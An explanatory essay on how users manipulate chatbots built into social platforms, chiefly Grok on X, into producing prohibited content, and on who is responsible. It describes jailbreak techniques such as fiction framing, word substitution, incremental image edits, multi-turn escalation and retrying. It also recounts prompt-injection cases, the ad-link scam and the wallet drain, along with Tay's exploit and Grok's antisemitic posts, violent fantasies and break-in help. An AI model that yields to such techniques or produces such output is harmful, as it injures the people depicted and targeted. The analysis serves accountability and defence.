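# Manipulating chatbots on social platforms into producing prohibited content, and who is responsible

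## What is different about a chatbot built into a social network?

An integrated chatbot is an AI system that a social network builds into its own service, so people can use it without leaving the platform. The best known is Grok, which the American company xAI launched in November 2023 and which works on X (formerly Twitter). It answers questions, joins arguments, and makes and edits pictures. Most chatbots reply in a private window, but Grok also replies publicly under other people's posts, from its own account.

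Some users steer Grok into producing prohibited content, meaning output that is illegal or that breaks only the rules of the operator, the company that runs the chatbot. Grok's operator, xAI, renamed SpaceXAI and then SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in 2026, blames those users. When two American states sued over sexualised images in November 2026, the company replied that the people who tried to make such material had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). This manipulation defence holds that a user who deliberately gets around the safeguards is responsible for the result, rather than the operator. The strength of the defence depends partly on who controls each step between a request and the published reply.

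### From a request to a published reply

In March 2025, Grok began answering posts that tag it, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives "Make this car black" as an example of a real request. A user could reply with those words and the tag @grok to somebody else's post containing a photograph of a car. The user chooses the wording and the photograph, and can attach more pictures. Requests are normally made in reply to someone else, and 79.8% of those in Bobek and colleagues' sample were inside an existing thread.

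A request about "this car" makes no sense without the post above it, so the system gathers that post and its picture. The person who posted them has no say in what happens next. The operator decides how much of the thread reaches the model. For a picture edit, xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, a guide for programmers, describes the input as a source image plus an instruction in ordinary language, with up to five images per request. Because the model reads a stranger's post along with the request, that stranger can also plant instructions in it, an attack called prompt injection.

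The operator then adds the system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. Only the operator writes it. xAI keeps a public copy of the prompts for the @grok bot on GitHub, a site for sharing code, on a page now named SpaceXAI. In July 2025 xAI edited the prompts to correct the model's behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the edits at the time and noticed that a line xAI blamed for offensive posts that month was missing from the published history. Outsiders therefore can't rely on the public copy as a complete record of what the model reads, though they can use it as a guide.

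An image request may change again before it reaches the image model. According to a copy of xAI's developer guide on the site Apidog, a chat model revises the prompt and passes the revision on. Other companies do much the same. OpenAI's *Images* reference lists a field for the revised prompt, and Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a version in which users can see and edit the new wording before they generate anything. A rewriter might harmlessly expand "make this car black" into two sentences about gloss paint and evening light. When the request is to sexualise somebody, part of the description comes from the company's own software.

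These guides describe a service for programmers, and the bot on X may not work the same way. The best evidence that it does comes from a lawsuit in London. Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British parliament, is suing SpaceXSI over sexualised images of her. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) quotes Asato as saying that the company admits it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". She is paraphrasing her opponent in the case, so her account deserves some caution. SpaceXSI says in its written defence that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". The two statements are compatible, because a user can write every word of the prompt while the company's software writes the text that the image model works from.

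The model then makes the picture. According to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a consumer-protection suit against the companies, this takes roughly three to five seconds for up to four images. Filters may check the result. If nothing blocks it, the @grok account posts it in the thread, so the requester first sees the picture when everyone else can.

Several companies are involved in these later steps. According to Baltimore, the xAI companies own and operate Grok, while X Corp. owns the platform that hosts and distributes the replies. They have belonged to one group since March 2025, when xAI bought X Corp. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announced its purchase of xAI in February 2026, and The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) lists both X and SpaceXSI among SpaceX's holdings. The model's developer,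 the bot's operator and the platform's owner therefore share a parent, but they remain separate companies, and plaintiffs name them separately.

The person shown in a photograph on X has no control over whether X's chatbot, Grok, edits it, and may not have posted the picture or ever used X. In December 2025 X added a button to its website for editing any image in a post with Grok, including other people's, as Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) described; the mobile app had offered the same thing since at least April. A group of American attorneys general later asked X to let users decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the DC Attorney General's announcement *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. Such a setting would cover a user's own posts but would do little for someone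 whose picture another person uploads.

### Where the guardrails sit

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop prohibited output. Operators have several kinds, and each acts at a different point in the chain.

| Guardrail | Where it acts | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Account limits | Before the request | Who is asking: subscription, age, country, past violations |
| Request filter | Between the request and the model | The wording, and sometimes the attached images |
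| System prompt | In the text that the model reads | Written instructions on what to decline |
| Refusal training | Inside the model | Habits that the developer trained in before release |
| Output filter | Between the model and publication | The finished text or picture |
| Removal | After publication | Complaints and later checks |

xAI used more than one of these in January 2026. It limited image generation through the @grok account to paying subscribers and announced technical restrictions on editing real people into revealing clothing. The first measure tells the operator more about who is asking and puts a price on the request. It does nothing to the picture that a paying user gets.

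A filter can also fail because it checks each request in isolation. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, meaning AI-made sexualised depictions of real people without their consent. They found that requests to change an outfit or a pose often looked innocuous on their own. The harm came from the combination of the request, the person in the source picture and the result. They conclude that safeguards have to assess the whole conversation, including pictures, before the bot posts anything. An integrated chatbot is well placed for this check because the earlier post, the request and the reply all pass through the same corporate group's systems.

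### Illegal content and content against the rules

The law and the operator's rules prohibit different things. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal in nearly all countries, and in many of them that includes material produced by software. Laws on sexualised images of adults vary more. xAI's January restriction followed these legal differences, as the company said it had blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal".

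According to Baltimore, xAI's written policies forbade all sexualised depictions of real people, while X's rules allowed adult nudity if the people shown had consented. An image of a real adult could therefore be lawful in some country and still break xAI's rules. An image can also comply with a company's rules and still be unlawful. SpaceXSI says it removed the images of Asato that breached its terms, including a video that showed her being drugged before an assault. It left others up, arguing that reasonable viewers would take them for fiction, but Asato maintains that the company is still liable.

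The difference affects what a plaintiff has to argue. Baltimore's suit rests largely on the claim that the companies misled consumers by advertising prohibitions that their own chatbot was breaking. That kind of claim doesn't require every image to have been a crime.

### Four steps in one

Making sexualised fakes of real people is older than Grok. What has changed, according to Fontana and colleagues, is the amount of work. It used to take four steps:

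1. Get a capable tool, usually a dedicated "nudifier" app or website or a specially trained model.
2. Find a picture of the target and upload it.
3. Generate the fake in private.
4. Distribute it somewhere else.

Each step used to take effort, and making the picture was separate from spreading it. Fontana and colleagues argue that X combines the four steps into one. The tool is part of the platform, the original picture is already there or the requester attaches it, and generating the result also publishes it.

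For the question of responsibility, the last of these changes matters most. Somebody who uses a private tool looks at the finished picture and then decides whether to post it, under an account of their own. With a tagged request on X, the requester decides before the picture exists and the company's account does the posting. (Whether this makes the company the author in law is a separate question.)

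A chatbot's public replies do not necessarily reach a large audience. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply in the spring of 2025 drew 44 impressions and no likes. But most of those replies were ordinary answers, and a degrading picture under a woman's own post can hurt her even if very few people see it. People can also still use Grok privately, through its standalone app and website. Baltimore, relying on reporting by the magazine *Wired*, alleges that these produce far more explicit images than the public bot does. Integration makes abuse quicker and public, but how explicit the pictures get depends on the model and its guardrails.

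Another difference is that people on a social network write for an audience, while a private chat involves only the user and the model. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audience gives people reasons to show off or provoke that are missing from private chats. Researchers can also count what the bot posts publicly, whereas the data of Fontana and colleagues include no private use of Grok.

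Few other integrated chatbots reply publicly like this. Meta has built Meta AI into Instagram and WhatsApp, and Bobek and colleagues cite the Instagram version as an example of an assistant that works only in private conversations. Snap launched My AI in 2023 as a contact in Snapchat's private chat list. X users can also tag AskPerplexity, a bot from the AI company Perplexity, but Perplexity doesn't own X.

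### What people mostly ask for

Most requests to Grok on X are unremarkable. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 pairs of requests and replies from March to May 2025 and used a language model to sort them by purpose. Requests for information made up 36.6%, checks on whether something was true 17.8%, debate 12.5% and jokes 9.9%. Harassment made up 0.4%, but a figure that small is only a rough guide because the sorting was imperfect (balanced accuracy against two human annotators averaged 0.767). The data were also collected before picture editing became widespread. Over three quarters of the users in the sample tagged Grok only once.

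Migliarini and colleagues examined 182,707 public threads from March to early October 2025 and found people asking Grok to settle political arguments. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent. An automated classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Migliarini and colleagues treat that as a lower bound, since X may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers collected the data. The figure also excludes pictures, because the classifier scored only text.

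Grok fact-checks quickly but often without citing a source. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Of these, 84.4% never received a Community Note, the correction that volunteers on X write and rate. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, but only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Grok may also have a social benefit. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compares 50 corrections that invoked Grok with 50 that people made directly. Those that invoked Grok attracted fewer personal attacks, but the sample is small, and people who invoke Grok may write milder corrections anyway.

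Few public conversations with Grok produce images. Fontana and colleagues gathered about two million of these conversations in February and March 2026, and Grok produced an image in 51,477 of them, roughly one in forty. About 3% of the image conversations they could analyse contained NSII. They argue that this share still amounts to a great many images when a system makes millions of posts. Because images are so small a part of Grok's public activity, an operator that shut off public replies to stop the abuse would mostly be cutting off answers to questions about the news.

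## How do users steer such a chatbot into producing prohibited content?

The simplest way is to ask for the content, which takes no skill where no guardrail applies. A language model writes text that plausibly follows from the text it is given, and developers train it further to follow instructions. An image model makes a picture that fits a description. Neither will refuse a request to depict a stranger undressed unless someone has trained it to refuse or added a filter.

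Much of the abuse on X around New Year 2026 seems to have been of this kind. Users could upload a photograph of a real person and ask for skimpier clothing, as DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, describe. Around half of a sample of 20,000 images that @grok made in the last week of December showed people in minimal attire, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). By mid-January the share was below 10%, which suggests that X had added safeguards and that many of the earlier requests had met no effective barrier. (The fashion may also have been passing.)

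Even after X announced new curbs on Grok, the chatbot sometimes produced sexualized images in response to open requests. Nine reporters tested it for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it sometimes complied even when they had warned it that the person shown did not consent.

### Disguising the request

Other techniques get around a guardrail that works at least some of the time. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests it should decline and adjusting it until it declines similar ones. Whether it declines a new request then depends on how closely the request resembles those examples. Filters that look for particular words are even cruder. A user who is refused can therefore try asking for the same content in a different form.

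Users can disguise a request as role-play or fiction by asking for the material as a scene in a story or a character's speech. This works because operators want models to help with fiction, such as crime novels, that depicts threats, crimes and bigotry. Training therefore teaches a model both to stay in the story and to decline harmful requests, and an elaborate enough story can lead it to comply. The fictional label often makes no difference to the harm, because a working recipe for a weapon still works when a character recites it. On X, the chatbot is already partly playing a role set by its operator, since Bobek and colleagues note that Grok has a deliberately humorous persona.

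Users can also disguise a request more simply, by replacing a word that might trigger a refusal with a milder one or by describing the look they want without naming it. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit by the researcher Lefkowitz of 43 incidents of sexualised Grok images, which identified substitute terms that users employed to get past safeguards. Users of Grok's separate image tool also frequently avoided explicit terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, which summarises an investigation by *Wired*. Because image models learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures, many different phrases lead to much the same image, and a user needs only one that a word filter misses.

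A user can also leave the prohibited content out of the request. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard showed reporters a prompt that never explicitly requested sexual or violent images but led Grok to make them. The technique had already worked on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard found that Grok would add nudity or gore with little or no instruction. This suggests a weakness in filters that examine requests, because the prompt contains almost nothing objectionable and only a check on the finished image would catch the prohibited content.

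When Axios tried the same prompt, however, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both results could be right, because these models choose outputs partly at random, so the same prompt can fail several times and then work. Retrying probably takes less skill than any other jailbreak. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, also told Axios that people could adapt the method to make deepfakes of real people, but the company did not report having done so.

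### Spreading the request out

A user can divide a prohibited request into parts that look harmless. With pictures, this often means a series of small edits to the clothing, fabric, pose or background, each starting from the previous result. A filter that judges only the latest change doesn't measure how much the picture has changed from the original photograph, and by the third edit the picture being edited may already be sexualised.

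Three quarters of the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed on X combined two or more kinds of edit. They call the practice incremental, which is a fair description of the edits, but the figure doesn't show that users usually proceeded step by step, because one request can ask for several changes. Some conversations do show a sequence, including one in which a user complained about Grok's previous picture and asked for a different pose. It is impossible to tell from these data how many people planned a series of innocent-looking steps and how many simply kept asking for more.

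Users also split a request between words and pictures. Fontana and colleagues describe people who gave Grok one image of the target and another of a costume, then asked it to transfer the outfit. The text mentions only a change of clothes, and both pictures may be ordinary, such as a portrait and a product photograph. A safeguard that checks the text and each picture separately could pass all three, because only the combination is prohibited.

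In text, the equivalent of small edits is escalation over several turns. A user starts with an innocuous question and moves towards the prohibited subject, building each request on the model's last answer. WizCase's *Researchers Bypass Grok AI Safeguards Using Multi-Step Prompts* reports a test on the model Grok-4 that combined two such methods, Crescendo, which escalates the requests in steps, and Echo Chamber, which plants suggestive context early and gets the model to elaborate on it. The researchers obtained instructions for making a Molotov cocktail without using an openly harmful prompt. Escalation works because the model processes the whole conversation, including its own replies, before every answer, so a reply that would be out of place at the start can fit the conversation after several turns.

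Escalation probably suits a private chat better than X. Most people in Bobek and colleagues' sample tagged Grok only once, and a long public sequence gives moderators and bystanders time to notice. But in a public thread, several people can each supply one of the steps, which a private chat doesn't allow.

### Letting the thread set the tone

On a social network, the surrounding conversation can help steer a chatbot into producing prohibited content. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that users began drawing racial slurs from Grok around March 14, 2025, a week after public tagging started. One user asked whether the name of a West African country was a slur. This was worded as a question about language, but a full answer is likely to mention the slur that the name resembles, so the user gets the word published under Grok's name without having asked for it.

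A leading question works even better if the bot has instructions to match the tone of the posts around it. In July 2025 xAI named several lines in Grok's system prompt as the cause of that month's offensive posts. One, reproduced in Willison (2025), was an instruction to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect it in the reply. Another was to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Because such instructions make the thread part of the request, a user can tag Grok beneath a string of insults and ask a loaded question about the group under attack without having to ask for a hostile tone.

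The user contributes to the result by choosing the thread and the question, and the operator contributes by telling the model to treat hostility as a style to copy. Calling the result a jailbreak would be odd, since the model is following the operator's standing instructions.

### Commands and links in other people's posts

In prompt injection, someone other than the user steers the chatbot by putting instructions in a post that it reads. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any outside material as a single stream of text, as longform.social explains, so it often can't tell an authorised command from a sentence phrased like one. The user may not know why the chatbot replied as it did.

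The two best-documented cases on X differ slightly from this textbook attack because in both, the attackers seem to have made the request themselves.

The security company Guardio Labs described the first in September 2025 and named it "Grokking". X restricted promoted posts, which advertisers pay to show to more people, to text, images and video, partly to keep out malicious links. According to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025), scammers got around the restriction as follows:

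1. They paid to promote video posts that used adult content as bait.
2. They put a link in the small "From:" field under the video, which X apparently did not scan.
3. They replied to their own promoted post, tagging Grok and asking where the video came from.
4. Grok read the field and posted the link in its answer, where people could click on it.

The link now came from the platform's own account, beneath a post that might have millions of views. Guardio's Nati Tal said that appearing in Grok's reply also improved the link's standing with search engines. The link sent people who clicked it through dubious advertising networks to fake CAPTCHA tests and software that steals information. Guardio reported the flaw to X, and fixes were under way, according to ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links*.

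The hidden field contained a link but no command. Grok accurately answered an ordinary question, and the guardrail that failed was X's advertising filter. The Hacker News says the fraudsters asked the question themselves, while SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025) mentions only "a user question" without saying who asked it. The mechanism is the same either way, since a viewer curious about the video could have asked the same question and unknowingly caused Grok to publish the malicious link.

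In the second case, in May 2026, an automated account called Bankrbot sent 3 billion units of a token called DRB from Grok's wallet to a stranger. Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts on X, and its service creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the transfer and values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000.

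Grok's wallet had received a membership token that expanded its permission to make transfers. The attacker reportedly sent the token, according to *Incident 1556* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply tagged Bankrbot and included an instruction in plain English, and Bankrbot made the transfer, which is recorded on the public blockchain. The use of Morse code is less certain, because the attacker's post is no longer available and CryptoSlate relied on other people's descriptions of it.

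Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had been returned. The developer also said that an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok to stop one model's output from triggering the other, but that this block was lost when the team rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) treats the transfer as an injection attack on both bots. That seems right for Bankrbot, which treated a translated sentence as a command, but Grok acted more like an interpreter. Translating Morse code is a legitimate service, and the translation was dangerous only because another company had let Grok's public replies trigger transfers. A filter on those replies could have removed anything that looked like a command to another bot, but spending limits or human confirmation at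 Bankr would have worked regardless of what Grok wrote.

### Tay, March 2016

Operators often describe manipulation as a coordinated group effort. The classic example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Within a day it was praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline.

A personal blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), pieced together a timeline from tweets and /pol/, a board for provocative politics on the anonymous forum 4chan. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00 on the day Tay launched. For hours, users of the board provoked the bot more or less at random and got some laughs. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with proof that they worked.

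Some users turned to Tay's repeating game after the chatbot refused a request. In one exchange shown in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, a user tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment on such matters. The user then got the remark through the repeating game. People also misused a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, by giving it a picture of Hitler. Microsoft had given Tay some vulgarity filters, BuzzFeed's sources said, but the filters didn't cover what Tay's own games could produce.

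There is little evidence that users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist, although many reports at the time said they had. Microsoft had encouraged the idea that Tay learned from conversation, and Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, wrote that it drew on racist remarks when it answered other people. The Verge searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed, according to its report, which is preserved in the AI Incident Database. Some were unprompted. The standard example is that Tay brought up Hitler when asked a harmless question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist.

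Exploring Possibility Space also claimed at first that the repeated phrases entered Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim the same day after finding no sign that Tay reused them. It interpreted the Gervais reply as the kind of garbled sentence such programs ordinarily produced. Nobody outside Microsoft could inspect the software, so whether Tay learned the phrases remains unsettled, but copying users' words is enough to explain most of the worst posts.

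Who wrote the words depends partly on whether the bot copied them or learned them. If the bot copied a sentence, the person who typed it is clearly its author, even if the bot's account publishes it. But a bot that learns from users can later reproduce one person's abuse in an answer to someone else's innocent question, and only the company that built the learning system connects the two people.

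Microsoft's first statement blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Walker was scornful and thought the company had mistaken a spontaneous subculture for a plot. Microsoft's claim had some basis. According to an IEEE Spectrum account, also in the AI Incident Database, a 4chan post linked to Tay and urged readers to flood it with bigoted language. Together with the instructions posted at 16:55, that amounts to encouragement and a shared method. There is no evidence of leaders, assigned roles or a plan made in advance, and according to the blog's timeline, the decisive discovery was an accident.

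Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, apologised on the company's blog and described a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft thus blamed both its users and itself. The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space thought the admission too narrow, because it implied that the company only had to test against more kinds of troll. The blogger suspected that the repeat command was left over from development and that ordinary quality control should have removed it. The blogger admitted this was a guess, but users needed no sophisticated attack to exploit the command.

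### Organised groups and copied trends

Reports on Grok from 2025 and 2026 describe several different things as coordination. The strongest evidence of an organised operation concerns the advertising scam. Guardio told The Hacker News that within a few days it had found hundreds of accounts doing the same thing, each publishing hundreds or thousands of near-identical posts until X suspended it. The company called this "very organized", a conclusion it drew from the pattern without identifying the people responsible. Hundreds of strangers are unlikely to have arrived at the same routine by chance. The linked domains also appeared to belong to the same system for distributing traffic.

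There is evidence that users share methods for producing sexualised images in groups. Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media has for a couple of years followed a Telegram community whose members trade ways around the guardrails of image generators, including Grok. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes his reporting and Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* relies on it, so the two count as one source. IBTimes UK mentions users who complained on Reddit and deepfake forums about tighter filters. People in such places know that guardrails exist and help one another get past them, though they may well use the methods alone.

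In the wave of images on X around New Year, users built on one another's prompts to get more sexualised results, according to Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made material. It saw "collaboration and competition" among them, Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk's Grok AI flooding X* reports. This needs no organiser because the request on X usually appears publicly, directly above the picture it produced, so other users can copy the prompts that work. Musk, the company's owner, added to the publicity by asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of Ben Affleck in a bikini and answering "perfect", as Mike Masnick recounts on Techdirt.

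A small number of persistent users can account for a large share of cases. In data from February and March 2026, Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users. The 170 users who had made more than one such request were responsible for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%. The researchers didn't test whether these accounts were in contact with one another, and a few determined people acting separately would produce the same numbers as a small coordinated group. The distinction hardly matters to an operator, since account limits would work against either.

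### Four different acts

People tend to call all of this "manipulation". For deciding who is responsible, it helps to separate four acts.

| Act | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | States openly what they want, whether or not a rule forbids it | The Reuters reporters, who told Grok that the subject had not consented |
| Deceiving | Gives a false account of the purpose, the person shown or themselves | A user who falsely claims to be the person in the photograph |
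| Circumventing | Shapes the request to get past a guardrail | The prompt that Mindgard tested |
| Hijacking | Turns somebody else's request, reply or authority to their own ends | The transfer from Grok's wallet |

An operator has the weakest complaint against a user who only asked for prohibited content. That user may have behaved appallingly, and may have committed a crime, but did nothing to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The operator has a stronger complaint if the user deceived the chatbot, though less so if the deception was easy to see through or the operator had no way to check. Fontana and colleagues found 57 requests in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and neither the researchers nor, presumably, Grok could tell whether that was true.

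The manipulation defence requires that the user circumvented a guardrail, which depends partly on what the user knew. Someone who asks for a bikini image because a more explicit request has just failed is working around a refusal, while someone who types the same words because they are common on the platform that week is only making a request. The same distinction separates Tay users who turned to the repeating game after the bot had declined from those who played it from the start. The resulting picture or post looks the same in both cases, so the best evidence would be a record of earlier refusals to the same account, which the operator usually holds. Proof that a Telegram group trades jailbreaks doesn't show that any particular image came from a jailbreak.

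Some cases also involve the operator's own conduct. According to a summary of the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), Stanford law professor Nate Persily thought the bigger question about Grok's offensive posts in July 2025 might be whether they came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along. Posts can have both causes, as when a user asks a loaded question and the system prompt tells the bot to match the thread.

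In a hijacking, the person who planted the link or command is at fault, but the account that tagged Grok may belong to someone else who only wanted to know where a video came from. In that case, a rule that holds whoever made the request responsible for the reply would blame the wrong person.

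## Was Grok manipulated into its antisemitic posts of July 2025?

Manipulation only partly explains the posts. Hostile users asked for many of the worst things Grok posted on July 8, 2025, and Elon Musk said the next day that the bot was too easy to manipulate. But the remark that set off the scandal answered a question about a screenshot, and xAI later admitted that it had changed the bot's instructions the night before.

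### From Musk's announcement to xAI's apology

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That Sunday, xAI changed the published system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that a version from two months earlier had only warned the bot against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media.

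On July 8, a user asked Grok about a woman in a screenshot. Grok identified her as the owner of an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg and accused her of celebrating children's deaths in the Texas floods. It then said of the surname, "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. The account belonged to a troll, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. The woman seems to have been unconnected to it, since what looks like the same video was on TikTok in 2021.

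When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. Far-right figures noticed, including Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab. Under Torba's post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into going further.

Other users asked Grok for violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and political commentator, and it wrote them. It also helped one user plan a break-in at his house, according to *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), an article on a Minnesota law journal's website. Stancil counted hundreds of such posts and described "a mob atmosphere" in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025).

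That afternoon xAI stopped Grok's text replies. The bot answered with pictures until 5:43 p.m. Pacific time, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* (2025). xAI also deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". The company apologized and gave a technical explanation late on Friday.

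### What xAI blamed

xAI blamed its own software. An update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, the company wrote in the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update changed code that runs before a request reaches the model. From about 11 p.m. on July 7, that code added a set of outdated instructions to what the model read.

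There were eleven of these instructions, according to a copy of the full statement on the page *Groks instructies*. xAI removed parts of the text to see which ones mattered, a method called ablation, and singled out three. Two were the lines about matching the tone of the post and replying like a human. The third described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

xAI said the instructions led Grok to prioritize following the earlier posts in a thread over answering responsibly or declining. The line about replying like a human also barred Grok from repeating what was already in the post, so it had to add something of its own. Its reply then became part of the thread it read before answering the next request, which probably made the problem worse.

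Musk's explanation and xAI's are partly compatible, because a bot instructed to copy its surroundings is easy to manipulate. Musk described this weakness but not its cause. xAI explained the cause, though it still wrote that it had switched Grok off "due to increased abusive usage". The cause matters to the manipulation defence because a user can hardly circumvent a guardrail that the operator has just disabled by mistake.

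xAI's and Musk's accounts conflict over the underlying model. xAI wrote that the cause was independent of it. But on July 12, in a post reproduced by Maginative, Musk complained that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt and found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If Musk was right, the eleven instructions triggered a problem that was already in the model, and deleting them did not remove it.

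Grok's own explanations for the posts are worthless as evidence. It told one user that a troll had exploited a prompt injection vulnerability, and told Stancil that Musk's "recent tweaks" had dialled back its "woke filters". A language model has no record of why it produced a particular post, and the user's question influences the reason it gives.

### Would the same requests have worked a few days earlier?

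One way to test the claim of manipulation is to change one factor at a time and ask whether the posts would still have appeared. For example, if Grok would have answered the same requests in the same way before the update, then the update doesn't explain the posts, and the users' role looks larger.

Stancil's case provides the best public evidence that Grok would have refused such requests earlier. On July 8 he asked Grok why it was now writing things that it "wouldn't dare" publish for racist accounts two days earlier. He told the Star Tribune that it used to refuse this kind of request. This is one man's recollection, and nobody has published a matched set of requests from before and after. Still, he had argued with such accounts on X for years and was well placed to notice a change.

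*No Grok No*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Grok's private version, on its own tab in X, apparently stayed normal while the public bot did not. This rough comparison suggests that the public bot's configuration was responsible, rather than the model. It can't show which part of the configuration mattered, because the public bot also read strangers' posts along with each request.

Other evidence suggests that Grok's antisemitic posts began before the update. On July 5, Grok wrote that Jewish executives "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios and relayed critics' complaints about their influence, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*. A user had tried to elicit that reply by asking whether a particular group ran Hollywood, but it came two days before the code that xAI blamed and a day before the change to the published prompt. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick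 of the American Immigration Council also pointed out that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new.

xAI's word for the instructions, "deprecated", raises a further difficulty. It normally describes code that was once in use. If these lines had run on X before, they had done so without a known outbreak on this scale, so something newer must have combined with them on July 8. The prompt change of July 6 is one candidate and a change to the model is another. xAI's ablations don't exclude either. Removing a line can stop the bad posts even when the line did harm only in combination with something else.

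Several observers doubted that a few sentences in a prompt could have caused the posts. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely. He said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that relying on one system prompt alone to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, objected that nobody can push other companies' models into racism and fantasies of rape with a small edit to the prompt. Both men spoke before xAI disclosed the eleven instructions, but their objection still holds, because none of the eleven mentions Jews or Hitler, and a model with more robust training should have refused anyway.

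The New York Times came closest to an independent test. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By the July 11 version, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, so small edits to the prompt do change what Grok writes. But a rightward shift in answers about taxes and government is very different from praise for Hitler, and the published prompts never contained the line about offending the politically correct.

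### Would the changed bot have done it unprovoked?

Now suppose that the update had gone live and the hostile users had stayed away. The answer differs from post to post.

| Post | What the user supplied | Likely without a hostile request? |
|---|---|---|
| The remark about the name Steinberg | A question about a screenshot | Yes, since it appeared without one |
| Naming Hitler | A leading question under Torba's post | Probably not in that form |
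| "MechaHitler" | Apparently a choice between two offensive names | Probably not |
| The posts about Stancil | Open requests for violence against him | Almost certainly not |

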